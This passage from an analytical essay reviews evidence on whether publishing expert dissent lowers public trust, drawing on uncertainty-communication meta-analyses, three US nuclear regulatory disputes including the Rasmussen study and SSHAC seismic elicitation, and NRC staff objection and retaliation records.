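| Does public trust fall? | People trust the regulator as much after reading a dissent, or lose more trust when a hidden one comes out. | People take disagreement for ignorance and disregard sound warnings. |
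| Do regulators act better? | Regulators that publish dissent catch mistakes that private objections miss. | They make the same decisions, only later. |
| Do opponents exploit dissent? | Opponents delay rules just as often when they have no official dissent to quote. | Courts or politicians block sound rules because of a quoted dissent. |
| Does publication silence assessors? | Assessors object as often and as frankly as they do in private. | Assessors soften their objections or stop writing them down. |

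Evidence on trust, court challenges and the number of dissents will need careful interpretation. If a regulator's finding was poorly supported, people who trusted it less after seeing the dissent were right to do so, and John and Moore agree that the aim is trust in experts who deserve it. Court records can show how often lawyers quote a dissent, but someone must still judge whether an overturned rule was a good one. A regulator may publish very few dissents because its staff are afraid to disagree or because they agree. To tell which, a researcher would have to ask them in confidence.

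## Whether visible disagreement lowers public trust

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how people react when experts disagree. They usually give participants a short text about a scientific finding, tell some of them that experts dispute it, and ask all of them how much they believe the finding and trust whoever reported it. Those who learn of a dispute tend to be a little less sure of the finding. The evidence that they trust the source less is weaker.

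### Counting harms and averaging them

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 48 publications describing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They sorted the texts by the kind of uncertainty mentioned: a gap in knowledge, an error range or probability, a disagreement, or the possibility that later research could overturn any finding. Disagreement, which they call consensus uncertainty, had the worst results. Of the 29 publications that tested it, 17 reported harm. Gustafson and Rice write that none reported a benefit, but their table lists one, a study of electromagnetic fields in which people who read about disagreement thought better of the state of the science. Error ranges either helped or made no difference.

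In seven of the 17 publications, the only harm found was lower certainty: readers thought the experts were less sure or became less sure themselves. But readers who learn that experts disagree and conclude that experts are less certain have understood the text correctly. Only four of the 17 found that disagreement made the message or its source less credible. One of those four was about the risks of tap water, which is fairly close to the work of a safety regulator. Another tested 120 students on health news.

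Counting results this way treats a study of 99 students like a study of 2,600 adults, and it can't show how large the harm was. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, averaged the results instead. They drew on 43 articles containing 71 studies and 62,895 participants. They measured each effect as *d*, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers within a group). Their averages for disagreement were:

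| What the researchers measured | Effect of reading about disagreement (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the matter seems | 0.41 | 0.26 to 0.56 |
| Credibility of the message or source | −0.08 | −0.19 to 0.02 |
| Attitudes and beliefs | −0.12 | −0.25 to 0.00 |
| Intention to act on the message | −0.12 | −0.24 to 0.00 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that disagreement slightly worsens attitudes and does not affect credibility. The effect on attitudes is only just statistically significant, and the claim of no effect on credibility is too strong. The two estimates are almost the same size and their intervals largely overlap, so disagreement may well slightly harm both.

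They also found that error ranges worsened attitudes by about as much as disagreement did (*d* = −0.15), whereas Gustafson and Rice had found no harm from ranges. The new figure comes from only three results, so it could easily change. But the two methods can also give different answers about the same experiments, because counting significant results misses a small effect that shows up only when the experiments are pooled. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* pools four experiments in which some people saw a statistic with a range around it. The ranges lowered trust in the numbers slightly (*d* = −0.15), although the drop was not statistically significant in some of the individual experiments. Gustafson and Rice's table attributes the harm in this work to vague verbal warnings, not to the ranges.

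### How much −0.12 is

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to rate their trust in the government's handling of COVID-19 from one to five. The standard deviation was about one point, so an effect of −0.12 would lower average trust by about an eighth of a point, too little to notice in a conversation.

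A shift of 0.12 standard deviations can still matter across a whole population. Suppose half the public supports a safety rule, and everyone learns that the assessors disagreed about it. If opinions follow a bell curve and the whole curve shifts by that amount, support drops from 50% to about 45%. The confidence interval is consistent with support ending anywhere from 40% to 50%. If support started at 80%, the same shift would lower it to about 76%.

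Whether a regulator should worry about a five-point loss of support depends on what it needs from the public. A vaccination campaign fails if too many people don't get vaccinated. A decision to license a reactor or restrict an AI model takes effect even if the public is unconvinced, so a small loss of support matters mainly if a politician or company already wants a reason to overturn the decision.

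Experiments on the opposite message had similar results. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combines 43 experiments in which people read that scientists agree about climate change, genetically modified food or vaccination. A single message had a fairly large effect on how much agreement readers perceived (0.55, on a measure close to *d*) and a small effect on whether they believed the facts (0.12). So people notice what they are told about whether experts agree, but change their own minds only slightly. This weakens the case for concealing dissent, because presenting a united front doesn't persuade many people either. The comparison is loose, since those messages concerned questions on which scientists do agree.

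### Trust in the finding and trust in the source

A patient whose two doctors disagree will rightly be less sure of the diagnosis, but may have no reason to think either doctor dishonest or incompetent. Surveys that measure belief in the diagnosis will show a drop in this case, but surveys that measure trust in the doctors may not. Much of the apparent conflict between the reviews comes from this difference in what surveys measure.

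In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) looked only at trust in the source. They combined 28 studies of communicating uncertainty of any kind and found no overall effect; 23 of the studies showed no significant change. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) reported a single experiment in which they showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people. Adding a numerical range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in the source.

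The result from the 28 studies is more reassuring about uncertainty in general than about dissent. If disagreement lowers trust slightly while error ranges and admissions of ignorance don't, averaging them together could hide the drop. Dries and colleagues found no differences between subgroups, but analyses of small subgroups rarely detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

Some of the studies were also poor tests because the comparison group read a text that already contained some uncertainty, such as the word "about" or "maybe", so the two groups' answers would be similar. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), a summary of the review for journalists, reports this flaw in 18 of the 28 studies. Dries and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the seven studies that had no major flaw of this kind, and again found no effect. Seven studies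 are enough to rule out a collapse in trust, but probably not a small decline.

The effect of disagreement also depends on the topic. In 2019 Gustafson and Rice ran an experiment with more than 2,000 people, in which some participants read about disagreement, others about another kind of uncertainty, and a control group about none. Disagreement did some harm when the subject was climate change but none when it was food labelling or dangerous machinery. They also describe a study by two other researchers, in which scientists lost credibility when the news included uncertainty about dioxin in sewage sludge but gained it when the uncertainty was about bringing back grey wolves. Guo and colleagues found that uncertainty of all kinds slightly lowered credibility in health stories but not in technology stories. The technology stories covered subjects such as nanotechnology and gene editing, in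 which most readers have little stake. People who fear losing their jobs to AI, or who use it every day, may react to uncertainty about it more as they do to uncertainty in health news.

Trust may also depend on whether experts contradict each other or share the same doubt. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment about whether aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease. People trusted the experts less when half of them asserted a link and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain. A regulator might therefore replace a split with a joint statement of uncertainty. That would be honest if the assessors were all unsure, but it would misreport two camps that were each confident the other was wrong.

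The same review includes two studies of cancer news with conflicting results. In one, readers trusted scientists more when the scientists admitted the limits of their own research. In the other, readers showed more trust when unaffiliated researchers raised the doubts. If the second result were confirmed, it would favour having outside reviewers of a safety case write the dissent, but two studies of news stories are too little evidence to decide who should write it.

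### Who reacts

Even when communicating uncertainty has no average effect on trust, it may raise trust in some readers and lower it in others. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They first asked 601 Americans how safe they considered COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants then read that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, and others read that there was no link. Within each group, some also read that the finding was uncertain and why. A second experiment, with 1,001 people, used the same design but asked about extreme weather and told participants either that hurricanes had become more frequent since 1900 or that they had not.

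When the text didn't mention uncertainty, people put more trust in findings that matched what they already believed. In the hurricane experiment, people whose beliefs fitted the finding one standard deviation better rated the information about 0.50 standard deviations more trustworthy. That gap fell to about 0.10 when the text mentioned uncertainty. In the vaccine experiment, it fell from 0.58 to 0.24. Mentioning uncertainty lowered trust among people who already agreed with the finding and raised it among people who doubted it, so average trust changed little.

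These texts described uncertainty in words and did not mention experts disagreeing, so we can only guess that a dissent would have the same effect. If it did, a regulator that declared an AI model safe and published a dissent might gain trust from people who fear the model and lose some from people who think the fears are silly. The gain could outweigh the loss for a regulator that half the country already suspects of serving the industry.

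There is some evidence that disagreement pushes people's beliefs further apart. In one of the experiments that Gustafson and Rice review, 338 students read about a scientific dispute over vaccine safety. Supporters of vaccines became more supportive and opponents became more hostile, presumably because each side found something in the dispute that suited its view. Dries and colleagues saw no polarisation in either of their experiments. Participants' beliefs shifted slightly in the direction the uncertainty implied, even among those who said they trusted the uncertain message less.

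### Split votes

None of the publications in Gustafson and Rice's table tested a claim about AI safety or a regulator's split vote. The closest is Branden Johnson's 2018 experiment, which tested whether 2,619 participants count votes when scientists disagree. Reading about the disputes made participants think the scientists were less certain, but did not significantly change the participants' own attitudes or how credible they found the scientists. These results mildly support publishing vote counts.

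In experiments with 3,331 participants, Aklin and Urpelainen told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts supported an environmental policy. More agreement among experts increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who distrusted them, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion. A regulator that conceals dissent to win over sceptics could therefore put them off. A smaller study of 159 people found that conflict between sources made genetically modified food seem riskier when the conflict involved government agencies.

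None of these experiments included a decision. When a regulator publishes a split vote, readers learn that experts disagreed and that somebody chose between them, sometimes against the majority. For example, the US drug regulator approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its outside advisers had voted against it. People might accept the disagreement but object to the choice, and an experiment that reports only the disagreement can't separate the two reactions.

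### When a confident statement turns out to be wrong

Most of these experiments measure trust within minutes of a single short text. Half of the texts in Guo and colleagues' analysis were under about 125 words. Gretton and Mastroianni, who work on behavioural science for the Canadian government, warn in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) that the long-term effects of admitting uncertainty may differ from the short-term ones. Long-term effects matter for dissent because the main argument against hiding it is that people may find out later.

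Batteux and colleagues came closer to testing this. In November 2020 they asked 328 participants to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group heard that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody yet knew about it. Both groups then read that, according to the most reliable research, the true figure was nearer 40%.

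Batteux and colleagues had expected the cautious announcement to reduce trust in the representative at first, but the two groups started with similar levels of trust. Trust fell in both groups after the bad news, and ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower in the group that had heard the confident announcement. That gap is roughly three times the effect of disagreement on attitudes. The test was somewhat unfair to the confident representative, because the result was 20 points below the confident estimate but only 10 points below the bottom of the cautious range. The confident representative had also promised that the vaccine would allow the government to lift restrictions, while the cautious one had said only that it might.

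In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues found a similar result with 800 people. Participants read a statement from a fictitious health authority that a new vaccine did not cause inflammation of the heart muscle, and later learned that new evidence had overturned it. The authority lost less trust when it had admitted uncertainty at the outset. Admitting uncertainty may not always help, however. Batteux and colleagues cite an experiment on geological forecasts in which cautious and confident forecasters lost about the same amount of credibility when something unlikely happened.

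These numbers allow a rough estimate of when publishing a dissent would leave a regulator more trusted than hiding it. Suppose that publishing lowers trust by 0.08 standard deviations, which is Guo and colleagues' estimate for credibility, and that hiding the dissent leaves trust 0.34 lower than publishing would have if events prove the dissenter right and the public hears about it. If *p* is the chance that both happen, the expected gain from publishing is 0.34*p* and the expected loss is 0.08(1 − *p*), which are equal when *p* is about 0.19. On trust alone, hiding the dissent would be better only if the regulator thought *p* was below about one in five.

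The larger number in the sum comes from a different situation. In both vaccine experiments the evidence changed, and no official was found to have hidden a known objection. Concealment gives people a reason to doubt the official's honesty as well as the finding, so the real penalty could be much larger than 0.34. It could also be smaller, because Batteux's participants read the correction straight after the announcement, while a real public might have forgotten the announcement by the time a correction came.

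A better experiment would tell everyone about the same safety decision and vary only whether and when they learn of the dissent. One group would read about it with the decision, another would learn of it from a leak a month later, and a third would never hear of it. The researchers would measure trust at the start, after the leak and some months later. They would also need a version in which the dissenter turns out to be wrong, since a regulator deciding whether to publish doesn't yet know whether the dissenter is right.

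## Nuclear reactor risk and three public disputes among experts

The experiments on trust end within minutes, so they can't show how a public argument among experts affects a regulator's rules. In American nuclear power, experts argued for years about emergency cooling, the overall risk of an accident and the danger from earthquakes, and each time the regulator eventually changed its rules or methods.

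### Emergency cooling, 1972–73

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt if the cooling water escapes. Plants have emergency core cooling systems to carry the heat away. In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted nuclear power and licensed it, issued interim criteria for judging whether these systems were good enough. The AEC's own research had helped raise doubts about the systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, traces the controversy to the design and construction of a test reactor in Idaho.

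Opponents of new plants tried to raise the issue in local licensing cases, with little success. One licensing board received 31 objections, rejected 17 and set only one for a hearing. It classed ten as challenges to the AEC's regulations or cooling criteria, and it might refer those objections to the Commission. In November 1971 the AEC announced a national proceeding to decide whether to amend the interim criteria or make them permanent.

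The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and included about six months of sessions. Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked on the critics' side, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, whose technical adviser was the Union of Concerned Scientists. The AEC appointed its own employees to the hearing board, so the critics could put their evidence on the public record but had to persuade people who worked for the agency they were criticising.

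The AEC closed the proceeding by issuing new performance requirements for the cooling systems. This is some evidence that the hearings strengthened the rules, but the AEC had called its first criteria interim from the start and might have revised them anyway.

The AEC went on issuing licences during the two years it took to settle the safety standard. *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973) reports that Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued the AEC that year for licensing twenty plants in reliance on the interim criteria. People who worry that open dissent causes delay could cite this case, but the utilities could tolerate a slow hearing because licensing continued. If the critics were right about the cooling systems, the delay put people living near the plants at risk.

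Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and it might well have split up the agency even without the hearings. The hearings had shown the AEC judging objections to its own criteria while also promoting the industry. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history that the NRC published, says Congress acted because of that conflict of duties. The hearings probably made the conflict easier to see, but the AEC had plenty of other critics by then. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two prominent scientists at one of its own laboratories, said that low-level radioactive emissions did more harm than it admitted. A senator was attacking its weapons tests in Alaska, and the environmental movement was growing. In September 1974 a technical leader at the Idaho laboratory resigned publicly and made serious allegations against the agency.

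### The Reactor Safety Study

The dispute over the overall risk of reactors grew out of a 1965 report that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) refused to release. The report updated an estimate the agency had published in 1957 of what the worst reactor accident could do. The consequences in the 1957 estimate were alarming, and nobody could say how likely such an accident was. Some experts refused even to guess, because a guess would suggest that the probability could be calculated. The consequences in the update were worse, since reactors had become larger. The AEC hired a contractor to supply reassuring probabilities and got figures between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lowest figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC didn't trust the figures and shelved the update.

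In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it. The AEC refused but committed to a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work with Saul Levine of the AEC and more than 50 contractors and staff. They used fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and trace back the combinations of failures that could cause it. An analyst who knows how often each pump and valve fails can then calculate how often to expect the accident.

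The AEC circulated a draft of its reactor safety report in 1974. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club replied that the draft seriously underestimated the hazards, as Gruss (1974) reported in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*. The NRC published the final version in October 1975 and announced that a person living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. It also said it had carefully considered all of the more than 1,800 pages of comments it received.

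Most readers of the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), would have seen only its executive summary, which answers questions such as whether a nuclear plant can explode like an atom bomb. In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the NRC, told the agency that many people thought the study had given a misleading impression of certainty. He asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC chairman instead set up a technical review of the whole study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. The seven reviewers included Frank von Hippel of Princeton, an official from the Environmental Protection Agency, and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry.

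Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues delivered their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* in September 1978. They admired the method and considered Rasmussen's study a substantial advance on earlier attempts. But they said its executive summary described the contents poorly, and found that his team had ignored or evaded some cogent comments from critics. They couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, though they were sure that its range of error was, in general, "greatly understated".

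### What was wrong with the error range

Lewis and colleagues gave three reasons for this. Data on many failures were thin, some of the statistics were questionable, and the team had no good way to quantify common-cause failures, in which one mistake disables several parts at once.

A made-up example shows why common causes matter. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps but needs only one. Each pump fails once in every 100 times the operators need it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. Now suppose the same crew maintains both pumps and, once in 1,000 times, makes an error that disables both. The chance of losing both pumps rises to about one in 900, about eleven times as high as before.

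However, nobody has good figures for the crew's errors. If the crew disables both pumps only once in 100,000 times, the chance of losing both is about one in 9,000. The estimate therefore varies tenfold with an unmeasured error rate, even if the engineers have tested each pump thousands of times. An analyst who reports only the uncertainty in the pump tests will publish a range that is much too narrow.

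This is a different mistake from exaggerating how safe reactors are. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a televised discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk itself. The review therefore only partly supported critics who said the reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen claimed.

### How the method came back

The NRC accepted the findings. In the policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough.

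The instructions to staff were more specific. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs if they took account of the criticisms, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They had to check whether past licensing decisions had relied on the study. They also had to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have the study, and after that could distribute the study only with the Lewis report and the policy statement attached. This was an unusually strong form of published disagreement, because new readers would get the criticism with the finding.

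Bartel quotes newspaper headlines saying that the NRC had called the study unreliable and revoked its support. Readers of these simplified accounts could easily have missed that the agency wanted to use the method more. The industry disputed the criticism. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's numbers were probably pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. An EPRI report described in *WASH-1400* (1981) concedes that the error ranges were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily "greatly" so, a word chosen by a panel that included EPRI's own Loewenstein.

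Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape slowly, and operators misled by their instruments made things worse. Safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which drain the water quickly. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks mattered more than people thought, and Lewis and colleagues had called the NRC's research on small leaks and human error inadequate. Neither group predicted the accident. Rasmussen's team had analysed reactors of other designs, and its analysis included no sequence in which operators switched off the pumps they needed.

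The Three Mile Island accident makes it hard to say how much the Lewis review improved regulation. Levine, by then the NRC's research director, was already trying to fill the gaps in the study, but according to Bartel most of the new work on fires, earthquakes and human error began after the accident. The NRC published a risk study of five plants in 1990, adopted a policy of using the method more widely in 1995, and issued a guide to using it for changes at individual plants in 1998. The review helped show researchers what to study, but the accident made that work urgent, and the agency might have funded much of it without the review.

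Bartel's history also calls for some caution because it draws heavily on a lecture by the NRC's historian and Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel and later ran the NRC's research office. Both had reason to see the episode as the rough beginning of a success. But the documents from January 1979 support their main point, since the agency endorsed the method on the same day it rejected the headline number.

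The case gives limited support for publishing disagreement. Critics made their objections public in 1974, and Rasmussen's team had the comments before it finished, but the NRC still praised the final study as "soundly based". It changed its position only after Udall, the chairman of a congressional committee, intervened and a panel that included an industry researcher agreed with part of the criticism. The public objections may have prompted Udall to act, but they weren't enough by themselves.

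### Two estimates of the same earthquakes

In the 1980s the NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the earthquake hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites in the eastern United States. EPRI made its own estimates for most of the same sites. Each group estimated how likely the ground at a site was to shake harder than a given amount in any year. Large earthquakes are rare in the east, so both had to rely on expert judgement. Livermore questioned experts individually, while EPRI put its geoscientists into teams to judge where earthquakes might start.

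Both studies came out in 1989. They ranked the sites in much the same order, but Livermore's hazard estimates were consistently higher, according to the US National Research Council. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI later asked a committee under Budnitz to recommend a better procedure. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) noted that the two studies' means differed significantly at most sites, while their medians were much closer. They attributed most of the differences to the methods used to collect and combine the experts' judgements.

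A small example shows how the combining can decide the answer. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly probability of an earthquake strong enough to damage a reactor. Two say one in a million (10⁻⁶), two say one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵), and the fifth says one in 1,000 (10⁻³). The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five:

(0.000001 + 0.000001 + 0.00001 + 0.00001 + 0.001) / 5 ≈ 0.0002

The geometric mean multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root. This is the same as averaging their exponents, which gives (−6 − 6 − 5 − 5 − 3) / 5 = −5, or one in 100,000.

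| How the regulator combines the estimates | Yearly probability | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of all five | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,900 years |
| Geometric mean of all five | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years |
| Median of all five | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years |
| Arithmetic mean without the fifth expert | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 180,000 years |

If the regulator's limit were one in 10,000 a year, the plant would fail under the first method and pass under the other three. The fifth expert's estimate accounts for about 98% of the arithmetic mean, so the mean would hardly change if the other four all cut their estimates tenfold. The geometric mean gives those four much more influence, but a single estimate of zero would make it zero.

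There is a good argument for the arithmetic mean, even though it looks unfair to the other four experts. If the regulator thinks there is a one in five chance that the fifth expert is right, that possibility alone adds a fifth of one in 1,000, or one in 5,000, to the overall estimate. If the other four share the remaining weight equally, the plant breaches the limit when the fifth expert's weight is above about 9.5%. To judge what weight the fifth expert deserves, the regulator has to see the separate estimates and the reasons for them, which an average doesn't show.

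Officials faced a choice like this with the real Livermore results. The draft of a Department of Energy (1992) seismic standard left out one contributor, known only as "expert #5", and the next version put that person back in. A reviewer objected that including the expert raised the peak shaking estimate by about 25–40%, and that the standard itself described several studies that justified leaving the expert out.

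### How expert elicitation works

The procedure Budnitz and colleagues recommended is called SSHAC, after their Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, and has four levels of effort. At the highest level, a team of two or three people runs the elicitation and takes responsibility for the result. The team needs to know the subject, understand probability and be able to manage an argument.

The team first chooses the questions that could materially change the answer. It then asks professional bodies and other experts for nominations and selects a panel with varied views. Everyone on the panel gets the same data and discusses what each question means, because much of the apparent disagreement in earlier exercises came from people misreading the problem. Two of the cybersecurity specialists in the pilot by Murray and colleagues made this mistake. Elicitation specialists also train the panel,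 since a good geologist may have little experience with probability.

The experts next debate the competing theories face to face. They may present their own, but their main job is to evaluate all of them. Each expert then gives a best estimate and says how uncertain it is. The team shows the experts the results, including how much each disagreement affects the final hazard estimate. The experts may then revise their estimates.

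In the next stage, the experts estimate what all the specialists in the field would conclude if they had the same information. An expert can say, for example, that her own figure is lower than most colleagues' would be. The team combines the answers into a distribution for the whole field, records the reasons and defends the result to outside reviewers.

Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of agreement among experts. Experts might all accept the same number, accept the same range of probabilities, agree that a range fairly represents the panel's views, or agree that it fairly represents the views of the whole field. SSHAC aims for the last of these. In the five-expert example, the person who says one in 1,000 could keep her estimate and still sign a statement that specialists' estimates run from one in a million to one in 1,000, with most near the low end.

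The committee tested the idea in workshops on how strongly earthquakes shake the ground. Experts disagreed about which single model to use, but when they assigned weights to all the models, their answers were remarkably similar. Some of their disagreement had come from being asked to choose only one model.

### What happens to the lone expert

The SSHAC process shows how widely experts' estimates vary, but it can also reduce the weight given to a dissenter. Budnitz and colleagues worry that with equal weights, one extreme estimate could "swamp" everyone else's. They cite an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity could strike throughout the Northwest. On a panel of five, that expert's view would get a weight of one fifth, but they suggest that one hundredth might be right if only one specialist in a hundred held it.

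In the example, giving the fifth expert a weight of one in a hundred lowers the arithmetic mean to about one in 65,000, and the plant passes easily. But the team has to judge how many absent colleagues to count. If it imagines adding four more experts who think like the first four, the fifth expert's weight is one ninth, the mean is about one in 8,600, and the plant fails. A team could therefore get the result it wanted by choosing how many experts to imagine.

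The procedure has some protection against this. SSHAC counts an expert as an outlier only if their view is unusual and also lacks solid data or reasoning, and the expert must have every opportunity to argue that the view is representative. The team has to explain any unequal weights in writing. However, the team and the rest of the panel decide whether the reasoning is solid. Budnitz and colleagues also reproduce rules from another seismic study that allowed the organisers to remove an expert who argued for one theory to the exclusion of all others. Such a rule might remove someone whose theory is baseless or, sometimes, the only expert who is right.

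The National Research Council reviewed the procedure and praised its careful choice of experts and structured discussion. But the review panel wasn't sure that experts could assess the views of their whole field. It also thought the full procedure would be too expensive for most projects and that some of the statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified.

The current version partly addresses the first doubt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* calls for the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the likely values around it and the outer limits. This wording should help a well-supported minority view, because the test is whether a view is defensible. The guidelines also require independent reviewers to follow the study throughout and write a closing letter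 on whether it captured the full range.

### Which disputes strengthened the rules

The earthquake dispute has the clearest link to a lasting change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that the gap between the Livermore and EPRI results led to the committee, and its guidance still uses the committee's procedure. The two sides also later worked together. According to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*, the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI spent four years on a joint model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, which replaced the models in use since the late 1980s. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the NRC asked every operating US plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, and the plants used SSHAC studies to do so.

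Fukushima explains the timing of those reassessments better than a dispute from the 1980s does. The dispute gave the NRC a method it could use once it decided to act. It's also unclear whether the new estimates are more accurate, because strong earthquakes are too rare to test them. Budnitz and colleagues hoped for results that would stay stable for five to ten years. Stability helps a regulator write and defend rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimates are accurate.

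The dispute between Livermore and EPRI was also easier to resolve than the earlier ones. Both groups accepted the same basic method and could compare their numbers site by site, and their sponsors had the money to investigate the difference. By contrast, the citizens' groups in the cooling hearings had to persuade a board of AEC employees. The critics of Rasmussen's study could send comments, but his team decided whether to answer them.

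These three cases can't show how often public disagreement improves safety rules, because historians are more likely to write about disputes that changed something. The AEC's unpublished 1965 update is at least one example of keeping disagreement private. The agency avoided embarrassment for about five years, until Gravel asked for the document and the AEC had to promise a much larger study. Keeping the update private did not strengthen the rules in the meantime. If the agency had begun the larger study in 1965, it might have discovered the importance of small leaks several years earlier.

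## Whether assessors will put dissent on the record

Outside critics drove the reactor disputes of the 1970s, but a regulator's own staff may see a problem first. They can help only if they are willing to put their objections in writing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a good place to check whether publication silences or protects staff who disagree, because it has had rules for staff objections since 1980 and has often asked employees whether they dare to use those rules.

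### Two ways to object

NRC employees who review a draft sign it before it goes out. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) gives the example of an inspection report on the Oconee nuclear plant, which ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed. Any of them could have refused to approve it by filing a non-concurrence, a form that requires the agency to reply in writing. An employee who loses a non-concurrence, or who objects to a position the agency has already settled, can file a differing professional opinion. A panel reviews the opinion, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal.

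The NRC's *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions* said employees had a duty, as well as a right, to state their best professional judgement. The agency promised to publish each opinion with its final response. Later rules give objectors more say over publication. The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* form has boxes for keeping the record private or making it public, and people who file opinions can also ask for publication. According to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, employees can file an opinion anonymously, but not a non-concurrence.

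Staff can therefore usually avoid publicity, so fear of it can't explain much of the silence at the NRC, though fear of managers and colleagues might.

### What happened to objectors

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) drew on interviews with 59 people, including 27 who had filed objections. Sixteen of the 27 said filing leads to some form of retaliation, and only nine thought the agency had directly addressed their objections. Even so, 18 said they would file again, and three said they never would.

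The auditors also listed 30 instances of perceived retaliation or discouragement, reported by 18 people. Some were serious. Two people said managers had moved them out of their area of expertise, and four blamed their objection for a poor appraisal or a stalled career. Others were about procedure, including six complaints that panels had missed the point or that managers hadn't carried out a panel's advice. Only one of the 30 was about the agency releasing an objector's name to the public. That suggests objectors worried more about their bosses than about publicity, though perhaps few of them had had their names published.

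The agency replied that the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus", so whether objectors were satisfied was the wrong test. This is partly fair, since people who lose an argument may feel badly treated. But the auditors also found a case where every panel member reported to a director who opposed the objection. The panel rejected it, and a second panel, independent of that director, reversed the decision.

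Later surveys of objectors had worse results but very few respondents. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* covers a 2014 review of non-concurrence. Of those surveyed about their own objections, 75% reported poor appraisals afterwards and 63% felt excluded from work, but the article doesn't give the number of respondents. *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a blog post defending the procedure, points out that the sample was very small and that unhappy users are the most likely to reply.

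The agency's enforcement office then studied reprisal more broadly. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains the study, but with the figures for past objectors blacked out because so few had taken part. Somebody leaked one of the missing pages to Dave Lochbaum, who ran the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), Lochbaum noticed that the 2013 results for people who had filed opinions were figures like 11% and 22%, which suggests nine respondents. In 2016, 100% reported a negative consequence, but he acknowledges that there may have been only one respondent, since every answer that year was either 0% or 100%.

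It is also hard to confirm that objecting caused the harm. In a 2010 audit described in the reprisal study, the inspector general found several people whose appraisal scores had dropped right after a non-concurrence, but could not show that the non-concurrence caused the drop. The study found about five reports of reprisal in three years. That could mean reprisal is rare or that victims don't report it, and the agency had no central record to check.

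### The people who never file

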